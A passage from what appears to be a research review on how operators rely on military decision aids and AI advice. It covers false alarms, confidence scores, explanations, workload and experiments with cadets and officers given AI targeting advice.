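The aid classifies 950 of the 1,000 tracks correctly, but only 19 of its 68 alerts, or 28 percent, are real. It can easily seem useless, because operators probably judge it mostly by its alerts, which they have to stop and investigate. They have little reason to think about the 931 harmless tracks that it correctly left alone. About one operator in five would also see at least five false alarms before the first real alert, and first impressions are hard to correct.

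An operator who says most of the alerts are false is correct, but ignoring them would be a mistake. A track chosen at random has a 2 percent chance of being hostile, and an alert raises that chance to 28 percent, which is a good reason to look more closely.

A designer could make the aid stricter to reduce false alarms. If it then caught 80 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would raise about 26 alerts, of which 16, or 62 percent, would be real. It would also miss four hostile tracks instead of one. Operators who investigate every alert would therefore investigate more hostile tracks with the more sensitive version. But if they have learned from its false alarms to ignore half the alerts at random, they will investigate only nine or ten hostile tracks, compared with 16 if they respond to every alert from the stricter version. The designer cannot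 choose the better setting without knowing how operators respond to each.

Graded alarms offer a compromise. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", led to better results than two-level alarms. In the example above, the aid could mark the 26 strongest alerts as urgent and the other 42 as worth checking when there is time. Only three of those 42 would be hostile, so an operator would have good reason to check the urgent alerts first.

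### Disclosing the machine's reliability

One simple remedy for poor calibration is to tell operators how often the machine is right. Gegoff and colleagues did this in a simulation where people managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people rejected more good advice when reliability was lower and accepted more bad advice when it was higher. A display with more detail about the reasons for the advice helped people accept good advice, and reject bad advice from the less reliable aid. It did not help them reject bad advice from the more reliable aid, perhaps because they did not examine the details closely enough.

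This result suggests a limit of any overall reliability figure. An operator who knows that a classifier is right 90 percent of the time knows how much to rely on it in general, but not which of its labels to reject.

To choose between the machine and their own judgment, operators also need to know how good that judgment is. The comparative feedback that eliminated disuse in the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) gave people this information. According to Abbass and colleagues, it worked even when it did not reveal the aid's individual decisions. They also report that people's favourable first opinion of an aid led them to misuse it when it performed worse than they did. Comparative feedback could plausibly correct this too. Armed forces could provide this feedback in exercises, where instructors know the right answers, but often could not in combat.

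General warnings to be careful seem to help less. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, whenever people's trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate, perhaps because it told them to look for errors without helping them recognise one. However, Romeo and Conti cite a 2023 study by Kupfer and colleagues in which people who knew that a hiring aid might be wrong checked its recommendations more thoroughly. In that study, holding people responsible for their decisions had no significant effect on automation bias.

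### Confidence in each piece of advice

A machine can also attach a confidence score to each piece of advice. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the machine is right, so that advice given with 70 percent confidence, for example, is right 70 percent of the time. In principle, calibrated scores show operators where to direct their attention.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested whether confidence information helps people use an automated aid. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The aid recommended one of the two and was right 75 percent of the time. For about half the students, the recommendation came with a confidence rating of "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the rating was lower, these students took longer and rejected more of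 the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. Overall, they did no better than the students without confidence information.

Low confidence is a poor reason to reject an aid's advice. Suppose an aid chooses between two options and is right in 30 of the 50 cases in which its confidence is low. An operator who rejects the advice every time will be right in only 20. Always rejecting low-confidence advice helps only if it is wrong more than half the time. Otherwise, the operator gains only by checking it and finding some of the 20 errors. In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter on aircraft icing, confidence information made pilots less prone to automation bias, but many reported that they simply disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, even though the advice was sometimes right.

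High AI confidence creates a different problem, because people may spend less time on a judgement yet still do worse than if they had followed the AI. Agarwal and colleagues paid 1,501 US adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw a calibrated estimate from GPT-4o, one of the most capable language models at the time of the experiment in 2024. People were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3 percent). They did better than the AI when it gave a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, judging 62 percent of those statements correctly. But when its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure.

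People checked less when the AI was confident but still failed to follow it, which can happen if they look briefly and give too much weight to what they see. Suppose a classifier gives a track a 90 percent chance of being hostile, and the operator glances at it and thinks it looks friendly. If such glances are right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the chance that the track is hostile is still 86 percent. But an operator who believes the glances are right 95 percent of the time will put that chance at only 32 percent and reject the label.

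Agarwal and colleagues concluded that this kind of overconfidence was almost entirely responsible, and that people gave the AI's estimates about the right weight. Participants were clearly too sure of themselves, since 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false were true. However, the conclusion about the cause depends on a model of how people combine information, and the researchers did not preregister that analysis. An earlier study they cite blamed too little confidence in the AI instead. The cause matters for training, because showing operators their own track record addresses overconfidence, but those who underrate the machine need to see how well it performs.

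In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

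Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than showing people the AI's estimate for every statement. Once the AI handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made no detectable difference. In an August 2026 update to the paper, the researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best division of work would barely beat the AI alone. They assumed that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as participants had responded to GPT-4o's.

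A similar division might suit the first sorting of reconnaissance images, but it would be hard to justify for attacks. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, whereas a wrongful strike can be much worse than a missed one. It also depends on calibration against known answers, which an enemy could upset by causing the machine to make confident mistakes.

### What explanations add

Researchers who study military displays often use a model with three levels of transparency. The first level shows the machine's goals and intentions, the second adds the reasons for its advice, and the third adds the outcome it expects if the operator follows the advice. Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested more transparent displays in a task of managing uncrewed vehicles. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people used the advice more accurately and their trust rose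 with greater transparency, but they did not take longer or report more workload.

The pattern was much the same among the 131 students. The less transparent display showed how the aid had weighted each vehicle's capabilities. The more transparent one also showed how the aid made its calculations, which environmental factors it had included, and their predicted effects on each vehicle. With this information, the students were more accurate and faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* found the same benefits in 2025.

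Operators can become more accurate without catching more of an aid's errors. Suppose an aid gives right advice in 75 of 100 missions. With a better display, operators accept 69 pieces of right advice instead of 60, but still reject 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Their accuracy rises from 75 to 84 percent. Similarly, in two studies by Tatasciore and colleagues, from 2023 and 2024, the benefits of transparency came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. In a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with greater transparency rejected less of the wrong advice.

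Results outside military tasks are more discouraging. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make people more willing to accept an AI system but often fail to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. Some people treat an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy without checking whether the explanation makes sense. Complicated explanations can overload people, and very simple ones can mislead them when the AI is wrong.

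The review may be too pessimistic because it included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance, and left out studies of trust calibration that did not address the bias. It could therefore have excluded a study in which explanations helped people accept good advice.

The most useful explanations are probably those that make it easier to check the advice than to do the task from scratch. With the uncrewed-vehicle display, for example, an operator can compare the environmental factors the aid considered with those on the map and notice that it left out a storm. A coloured patch over the part of an image that influenced a classifier gives the operator nothing similar to compare it with. In a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes, and explanations reduced over-reliance, but only under certain conditions. They propose that people weigh the effort of using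 an explanation against its benefit, so an explanation that is easy to use helps most when the task is hard.

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such measures with 199 people who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. People who were made to think first relied on wrong advice less than those who received simple explanations, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited most. However, participants found the process more demanding and liked it less, so armed forces may get misleading results if they choose a display by asking operators which one they prefer. None of these experiments tested targeting advice, although Israeli researchers have tested explanation features with military personnel who receive such advice.

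### Fluent but false output

A language model can write a clear, confident summary that contains a false statement. Suppose a staff officer asks for a summary of twenty intelligence reports, and the model places an enemy unit in a village that none of the reports mentions. The false sentence looks like all the others, so the officer would have to check every claim against the reports to find it, which could take longer than writing the summary without the model.

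People often follow wrong answers from language models, as they did in Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiments. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when the model they used for diagnosis was wrong.

It is less clear whether fluent writing makes people accept wrong output. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that had tested it directly. People also accept wrong output that is not fluent. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites research in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers could give analysts the same false claim as either a polished paragraph or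 a terse list, with equally easy access to the sources, and compare how often they caught it.

A calibrated confidence score might help more than a change of tone. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether each statement was true or false, recorded the probabilities it assigned to the two words, and adjusted these using the share of similar statements that were true. An intelligence unit could do something similar for individual claims in a summary. But it would need many past claims with verified answers, which may not exist for an enemy that hides its movements.

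### Recovery after failure

A machine's failure can change how people treat it as a teammate as well as what they think of it. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play a computer game in which they and a robot moved boxes out of a house. Heavy boxes needed two carriers, so the robot sometimes called for help. Everyone first played with a competent robot, but in the second game half had one that broke boxes, put them in the wrong place or collected them out of order.

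| | Competent robot, first game | Competent robot, second game | Failing robot, first game | Failing robot, second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 4.02 | 4.15 | 1.44 |
| Seconds to respond to a call for help | 12 | 7 | 15 | 30 |

In the group whose robot failed, trust fell sharply and people took twice as long to help it, while those with a competent robot became faster. The reported effect on response times was small and only just statistically significant. Response times varied greatly between people, so a few very slow responses could have raised the average. Slower help may also have been a sensible choice, since helping a robot that drops boxes leaves less time to carry light boxes alone. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes in behaviour may have reflected efficiency.

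Whatever the motive, slow help could make the robot look even worse. Suppose a pilot who no longer trusts a drone wingman takes 30 seconds instead of 15 to answer its request to confirm an object. If the object has left the camera's view by then, the pilot may count the loss as another failure by the drone. Trust could then keep falling even after the original fault was fixed.

The experiment could not show whether trust recovers, because the robot never returned to normal. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025), a thesis that discusses a soldier on a reconnaissance mission with a robot, distinguishes building trust for the first time from repairing it after a violation. A violation is anything the machine does that lowers a person's trust, so it need not be a mistake. An autonomous wingman that suddenly leaves formation to avoid a missile the pilot cannot see may lose the pilot's trust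 even though it acted correctly.

The best way to repair trust depends on what went wrong. If the wingman was right to leave formation, a brief explanation could restore warranted trust. If it mistook a cloud for a missile, an apology might restore the pilot's trust without fixing the fault. It would be more useful to tell the pilot that the sensor fails in thick cloud, so that the pilot could distrust it there and keep relying on it elsewhere. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest apologies and explanations as possible remedies but did not test them. For machines that still perform well, comparative feedback like that of Dzindolet and colleagues is more promising.

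A higher trust score after an apology would not be enough to show that the repair had worked. Suppose that, after a failure, operators accept 50 percent of the machine's right advice and 20 percent of its wrong advice. If an apology raises these figures to 80 and 50 percent, operators trust the machine more but are no better at telling right advice from wrong. A repair that raised only the first figure to 80 percent would restore the machine's usefulness without making its errors more dangerous.

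## Experiments that vary workload and machine behaviour together

An aid that raises many false alarms can be useful to an operator with plenty of time and nearly useless to a busy one. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on another. An experiment that varies only the aid or only the time will miss it. Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that it is difficult to predict when people will use automation, because trust, workload and risk interact and individuals differ widely.

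### A time budget for checking alerts

The aid in the earlier air-defence example raised 68 alerts in 1,000 tracks, and 19 of the alerts were for hostile tracks. If each alert takes 30 seconds to check, the operator needs 34 minutes for all of them. An operator with ten minutes can check 20. If they choose the 20 at random and judge each one correctly, they will find about 6 hostile tracks and leave about 13 unchecked.

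The stricter version of the aid raised 26 alerts, 16 of them real. The graded version marked those 26 as urgent and the other 42 as less urgent. The table shows how many hostile tracks the operator would find with each version.

| | Ten minutes | 34 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive aid | about 6 | 19 |
| Stricter aid | about 12 | 16 |
| Graded aid | about 12 | 19 |

With 34 minutes, an operator finds 19 hostile tracks using the sensitive aid and 16 using the stricter one. With ten minutes, the operator finds only 6 using the sensitive aid but would find about 12 using the stricter one, because it wastes less of the operator's time. Measuring the effects of the stricter aid and the shorter time separately, then adding them, would give a prediction of only 3. A laboratory that tested both aids only on unhurried volunteers would recommend the sensitive aid, which is the wrong one for a busy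 crew.

### How workload and unreliability reinforce each other

An unreliable machine gives the operator more to check, which raises workload and leaves less time for further checks. The operator must then let some errors pass or take the task back from the machine. Taking it back can raise the workload further. For example, checking 1,000 tracks by hand at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours.

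Researchers have found evidence for individual steps in this loop. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which workload rose as an autonomous teammate became less reliable, because operators took more manual control. It also cites work in which operators neglected to monitor machines during busy periods that the machines had not caused. In Daly's simulated air battle, busy participants accepted more recommendations from a system they had reason to doubt, which is one way errors can get through.

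The loop between workload and trust can settle or keep getting worse. An operator who stops checking the machine also stops finding errors, so their workload falls and they have no new reason to distrust it. Another operator who catches the first few errors may check more, become overloaded and grow more suspicious. The same machine could therefore leave one operator relaxed but often wrong and the other exhausted, and averaging their trust scores would hide both problems.

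To test the whole loop, researchers would need to record workload, checks and missed errors every few minutes. If heavy workload causes operators to miss checks, workload should rise before checking falls. A questionnaire at the end of the session could not show which came first.

### Complacency when tasks compete

Complacency is monitoring a machine less closely than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought together research on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately. It explains both as problems of attention, which competing manual tasks draw away from the machine.

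This explanation implies an interaction between workload and reliability. An operator with a single screen loses little by watching a machine that is almost always right. If the same operator must also answer a radio and manage fuel, every glance at the machine takes time from those tasks, and few glances catch an error when the machine is reliable. Checking less may then be sensible. To show that it is complacency, a researcher has to compare the errors the operator would have caught by checking more with the radio calls and fuel problems they would have missed.

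Car drivers show a similar pattern. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that when drivers were also doing something unrelated to driving, they were less aware of the situation with automation than when driving manually. Highly automated cars let drivers turn to other tasks, whereas drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to watch the road. Findings on workload are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some studies found an unsuitable level of workload with partial automation, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Drivers can often put their phones away, but military operators cannot drop a second task they have been ordered to do.

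### When more automation helps and when it hurts

Giving a machine more of the task changes its behaviour and the operator's workload at the same time. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, from several fields, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the machine does more of a given step or also takes over later steps, such as choosing an action after analysing the information.

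For each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions by degree of automation and calculated how closely this order matched the order of the results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the result rises with automation.

| Result | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | 0.51 |
| Performance when the operator takes over after a failure | −0.34 |
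| Workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work and tended to reduce workload, though the effect on workload was not statistically significant. It also left people less able to take over when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when machines went beyond analysing information and helped people choose what to do. An aid that recommends a strike may therefore be riskier in this respect than one that only labels a building.

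Because tau uses ranks, it does not show how many errors automation prevents or causes, which a commander needs to know when choosing how much automation to use. If more automation prevents 4 errors per 100 cases when it works and adds 30 per 100 when it fails, it reduces total errors only if it fails in fewer than about 12 percent of cases.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not hold in complex ones. They would rather observe work in complex settings and draw design principles from it. Their objection applies particularly to a headquarters, where several people and machines share the work and one operator's unchecked error may become another's input.

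### Levels of autonomy with four drones

Rebensky and colleagues compared four ways of sharing a task between a person and four simulated drones. Their 41 participants had an average age of 24, and the researchers do not describe them as military. In each five-minute mission, the drones photographed soldiers along several routes. Participants had to identify each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a route without enemies for a convoy.

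In the manual condition, participants labelled every photograph themselves. In the advice condition, the drone suggested a label but participants still had to select one. In the consent condition, the drone selected the label and participants confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone labelled and confirmed the photograph, and participants could correct it afterwards. The drones found about 92 percent of the soldiers in every condition, and their labels were about 92 percent accurate.

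| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The consent and veto conditions were better than the other two for accuracy, workload and stress. Consent produced better results than advice even though the drone's suggestions were equally accurate in both. In the consent condition, the menu already showed the suggested label, and participants were told that the drone had "marked" the target rather than that it "thinks" it knows the type. With about 24 targets in five minutes, participants had only 12 or 13 seconds for each, so saving a menu choice could free time for checking. The change in wording may also have contributed.

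As the drones took over more of the labelling, participants left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected, and they left the most in the veto condition. Rebensky and colleagues favour consent because it reduced workload while keeping people involved. However, consent did not differ significantly from veto in accuracy, workload or stress, and one or two wrong routes among 41 people are too few to show a difference between the conditions.

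Questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the four conditions either. The researchers had excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of manual photographs were far from the average. Excluding them may have made differences in trust harder to find, since extreme reactions were part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

Every mission used four drones of the same reliability, so the experiment does not show whether consent would still work well under a heavier load. With eight drones, participants might not have time to review each label and might confirm them all. Consent would then let through as many errors as veto, even though the records would suggest human control.

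### Simulator studies of drones and wingmen

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) varied workload and the quality of advice in the same experiment. Of their 28 participants, 11 had served in the armed forces and five had operated drones or their sensors. The participants searched a simulated Houston for 20 tornado survivors and delivered supplies. They directed four drones in the light-load missions, and eight drones over an area almost twice as large in the heavy-load missions. The recommended routes switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning.

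Participants found 91 percent of the survivors under light load and 83 percent under heavy load. Load had no detectable effect on their trust or on how they responded to recommendations. After reading the recommendations, they accepted 71 percent of the good ones and 26 percent of the poor ones.

This does not contradict the loop, because participants had time to check the recommendations. They received fewer than eight sets on average in a 12-minute mission, and they opened 81 percent of the 841 sets before deciding. Hartzler and colleagues also suspect that the workload was too low. Participants may have found fewer survivors because the same 20 were spread over a larger area, rather than because of workload.

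One flaw in the software could have made workload and reliability interact. The system calculated each route from the drone's position at that moment and did not update it, so if a participant accepted the route later, the drone first had to fly back to that position. A busy operator who took longer to reply would therefore have received worse help from the same system.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) ran this kind of experiment in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen of their 28 participants were pilots with military backgrounds and an average of about 1,600 flight hours. The other 14 had little or no flying experience. Each participant directed four uncrewed wingmen from a tablet in the cockpit during attacks on enemy air defences.

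The wingmen's combined sensors gave each of five tracks a percentage score for confidence that it was a real target rather than a decoy. A score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score by opening the readings from individual wingmen, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right. In half the missions, some fishing boats became hostile and participants had to fly around them.

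In Scielzo and Lin's study, participants' average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in missions where the advice was good or started well, and 2.37 where it was bad or started badly. Hartzler and colleagues had found a similar effect of first impressions, with participants rejecting more good routes when a mission began with poor ones. But Scielzo and Lin's text and table of conditions differ on when the advice was accurate in two of the four missions, so their result on first impressions is uncertain.

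The experiment also cannot show how workload and accuracy act together, because the busier missions had much more accurate advice. The advice was accurate for 7 of the 10 tracks in the two missions with hostile boats. In the other two, it was accurate for 3 according to the paper's text, or 2 according to its table. Scielzo and Lin add that avoiding the boats may not have been demanding enough.

One of their results might reflect the loop. In the mission with hostile boats and bad early advice, participants who reported a higher workload followed fewer recommendations (r = −0.51) and identified fewer tracks correctly (r = −0.45). The workload could have kept them from using the advice, or distrust could have created extra work. The researchers found no such correlations in the other missions.

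Scielzo and Lin write in their introduction that when wingmen disappoint a pilot, the resulting distrust and extra workload can lead the pilot to micromanage them. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their results don't include how often pilots intervened. Hartzler and colleagues found that participants interacted with each drone an average of 8.6 times per mission when they had four drones and 5.4 times when they had eight, or about 34 and 43 interactions in total. People worked harder with eight drones but gave each one less attention. Comparing such counts before and after a wingman's mistake would show whether distrust leads to micromanagement, and whether pilots with more wingmen have enough time for it.

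Interactions are also hard to detect with samples of this size. In a simple experiment with four equal groups, the interaction is the difference between two differences, and its standard error is twice that of the average effect of either factor. Researchers therefore need about four times as many people to measure the interaction as precisely as the average effect.

### A task battery for separating workload from reliability

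Researchers also need tasks in which they can change the workload without changing the machine, and the machine without changing the other tasks. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, describe software that allows this. It has four tasks based on flying, which people without pilot training can learn:

- switching off lights as they come on
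- tuning a radio to spoken instructions
- keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick
- moving fuel between tanks.

The researcher sets how often events occur in each task and, separately, how well the automation performs it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants can turn the automation on and off, which gives a record of when they rely on it. They can also rate their workload from 1 to 10 at regular intervals without stopping the simulation.

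A researcher could use the battery to combine light and heavy workload with good and poor automation. Letting participants choose whether to switch the automation on would show whether heavy workload increases their willingness to use poor automation more than their willingness to use good automation. The researcher could also lower the automation's performance partway through and measure how long participants take to switch it off under each workload.

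However, "reliability" has an unusual meaning in two of the tasks. When automation controls the lights or the radio, it always gives the right response but delays it:

delay = time limit × (1 − reliability / 100)

With a ten-second limit, a reliability of 75 means the machine responds correctly after 2.5 seconds, and a reliability of 50 means it does so after 5 seconds. Lower reliability delays the response but never makes it wrong, so these two tasks cannot reproduce errors such as a classifier labelling a friendly aircraft as hostile. Studying such errors would require another task. Vogl and colleagues present the battery as a research tool and report no experiment on trust.

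### Handovers, interruptions and adaptive displays

The loop might be weaker if the machine took over tasks, interrupted operators or explained itself at better times. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's harms to designers who fix in advance what the machine does and how much control it has. Adaptive automation instead adjusts the division of work as conditions change, for example by taking over the radio when an operator falls behind.

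The army's task battery can make such handovers, either by prompting participants to turn on the automation when their performance drops or by taking the task away until performance recovers. A forced handover gives immediate relief, but it puts the machine in control just when the operator is least able to supervise it. The operator must also take the task back later, and the meta-analysis suggests that people do this less well after more automation. Whether forced handovers help probably depends on the machine's reliability. An experiment could test this by comparing forced and voluntary handovers with reliable and unreliable automation.

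An alert can also wait until the operator has a free moment, as the graded aid's less urgent alerts could. But alerts about the three hostile tracks among them would wait too. An experiment would need to measure this delay as well as the operator's workload, because a display that holds back alerts could reduce workload simply by hiding threats. Even a flashing alert may not get the operator's attention. Hartzler and colleagues' participants often ignored a flashing request to rate their trust until a researcher reminded them, although they might have responded faster to a warning about an enemy.

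Swaroop and colleagues' experiment under time pressure gives better support for asking operators to judge a case before they see advice. But if this first judgement adds ten seconds to each 30-second check, an operator with ten minutes can check 15 urgent alerts instead of 20, with about nine hostile tracks among them instead of twelve. To find as many hostile tracks as before, the operator would have to be about a third more accurate at recognising them. A crew might therefore reserve this step for decisions to fire.

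Displays that adapt to the operator's mental state are still largely a proposal. In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) describe a system that would estimate workload, stress and emotion from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements. It would combine these estimates with information about the AI's performance and the situation, and adjust its explanations accordingly. For example, an overloaded operator would get a short summary, and one doing an unfamiliar task would get more guidance. They have not tested the system. It would depend on physiological estimates that do not reliably distinguish distrust from workload, so it might respond to a busy operator as though they doubted the machine.

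Some of the rules Fernando and colleagues propose could make calibration worse. When the AI performs badly, they suggest correcting the problem, falling back on another option or reassuring the operator to restore trust. The first two could help, but reassurance would encourage people to rely on a machine just when it deserves less trust. A short summary could also leave out the detail that would have revealed an error, reducing workload by removing the operator's chance to check.

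An adaptive display might outperform a fixed one only because it shows less text on average, so comparing the two would not be enough. Researchers could give a third group the same changes at times unrelated to their own workload, for instance by replaying the changes another participant received. If the adaptive display worked as intended, its users would reject more of the wrong advice than this third group, but no more of the right advice.

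## Experiments with military personnel who receive AI targeting advice

Military personnel took part in some of the earlier experiments, but few of them received AI advice about whom or what to attack. In three other experiments, military personnel did receive such advice.

Three experiments with military personnel measured different things, and their results seem to conflict. US cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians did. Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the information came from an AI system than from a human analyst. Australian trainee officers made much the same decisions with or without AI labels on their screens. None of the three groups simply did what the machine advised, but the experiments didn't test people at the end of a long shift.

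### AI knowledge and reliance among civilians

The West Point cadets' aircraft task comes from an earlier study of civilians, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn gave the task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The practice rounds and the random mix of right and wrong advice were the same as at West Point.

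Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, those who knew a little to rely on it too much, and the best informed to fall in between. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The researchers scored each respondent's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, familiarity with the topic, and experience of programming and of using AI.

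In the study's statistical model, people with the lowest AI background scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent and fell to 16 percent at the highest scores. The fall is less certain than the rise because the study had few people with a strong background in AI. Only about a quarter of respondents scored above 0.31, and nobody scored above 0.86. The model's coefficients imply that the 16 percent figure is the prediction for a score of 1, and that the prediction for 0.86 would be about 19 percent.

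Half the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a sign of automation bias. Respondents who got fewer than three practice rounds right provide better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. When those with little background in AI switched to the AI's answer, the switch was an improvement only about half the time. Among those with the most background, it was an improvement nearly 70 percent of the time.

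Self-confidence mattered too, which fits Lee and Moray's rule. Respondents who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. Respondents also switched slightly more often if they read that the AI had been extensively tested, but mainly if they already had a fairly high opinion of AI.

These civilians are an imperfect baseline for military operators because, as a group, they did barely better than chance. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who follows wrong advice because they cannot make sense of the wing shapes is hardly showing automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect military personnel to perform the task differently from the public, but the cadets' practice scores later provided one.

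### Cadets and civilians on the same task

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment in return for a tiny course bonus. The researchers compared them with the 702 respondents in the civilian study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 77% | 52% |
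| Background in AI (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| General trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switched after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched when the source was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when testing was still under way | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets and civilians had almost the same general trust in AI, but the cadets changed their answers only about half as often. Despite their similar trust scores, the groups also differed on whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. More cadets rejected this claim than accepted it, while among civilians the share who accepted it was about 27 percentage points larger than the share who rejected it.

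Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, partly because they switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The cadets' response also fits Brookings' *Trust but verify*, in which officers' willingness to work with AI depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations.

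In this experiment, the advice was right half the time under both descriptions, so the descriptions could not help the cadets decide when to follow it. With only two possible answers, the advice was no better than guessing, and anyone who could identify the aircraft would have done best to ignore it. Paying attention to test results makes more sense in service, where a well-tested aid should be right more often.

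The experiment therefore favours people who are reluctant to change their minds. The cadets were more reluctant than civilians after human advice too, with good reason, since they were better at the task. Their low rate of automation bias could come from this general reluctance rather than from good judgement about AI. An experiment with an aid that is right 90 percent of the time would help to distinguish these explanations, because cadets who refused to switch would then miss many correct answers.

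### What the 44 and 45 percent include

Cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at similar rates. This may not mean that cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians, because the rates probably include many people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to reject.

According to Kahn and colleagues' description, they looked for both errors in the easier rounds, when the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. The number of trials they report is too large for that. Each civilian had five easier rounds, and the advice came from the AI in four of the nine experimental conditions:

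702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

The reported total for the civilians is 1,592. The same calculation for the 236 cadets gives 524, and the reported total is 516. Both totals therefore match the number of easier rounds in which the AI gave any advice. Since the advice was random and there were only two possible answers, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds, or roughly 800 for the civilians and 260 for the cadets.

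The error counts also support this. Kahn and colleagues count 143 cases of automation bias and 718 of algorithm aversion among civilians. Both errors require a civilian's first answer to differ from the AI's advice. Chance would produce about 800 such disagreements, but the two errors alone total 861, even before adding the civilians who correctly took or rejected advice. Most likely, "rejected right advice" includes everyone who kept their answer when the AI was right, including those whose first answer was also right.

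This matters less for wrong advice. In a separate analysis of only the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. These rates are about double the original ones, as expected if the original totals also included the rounds with right advice. The gap between the groups remains, but its size is uncertain. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61 percent lower than the civilians' (95 percent confidence interval, 19 to 81 percent lower).

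For correct advice, a rough reconstruction gives results quite different from the published rates. It assumes that the advice was correct in exactly half the rounds and that first answers were as accurate as in practice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice that contradicted a right answer | 199 | 414 |
| Followed | 20 (10%) | 143 (35%) |
| Right advice that contradicted a wrong answer | 59 | 382 |
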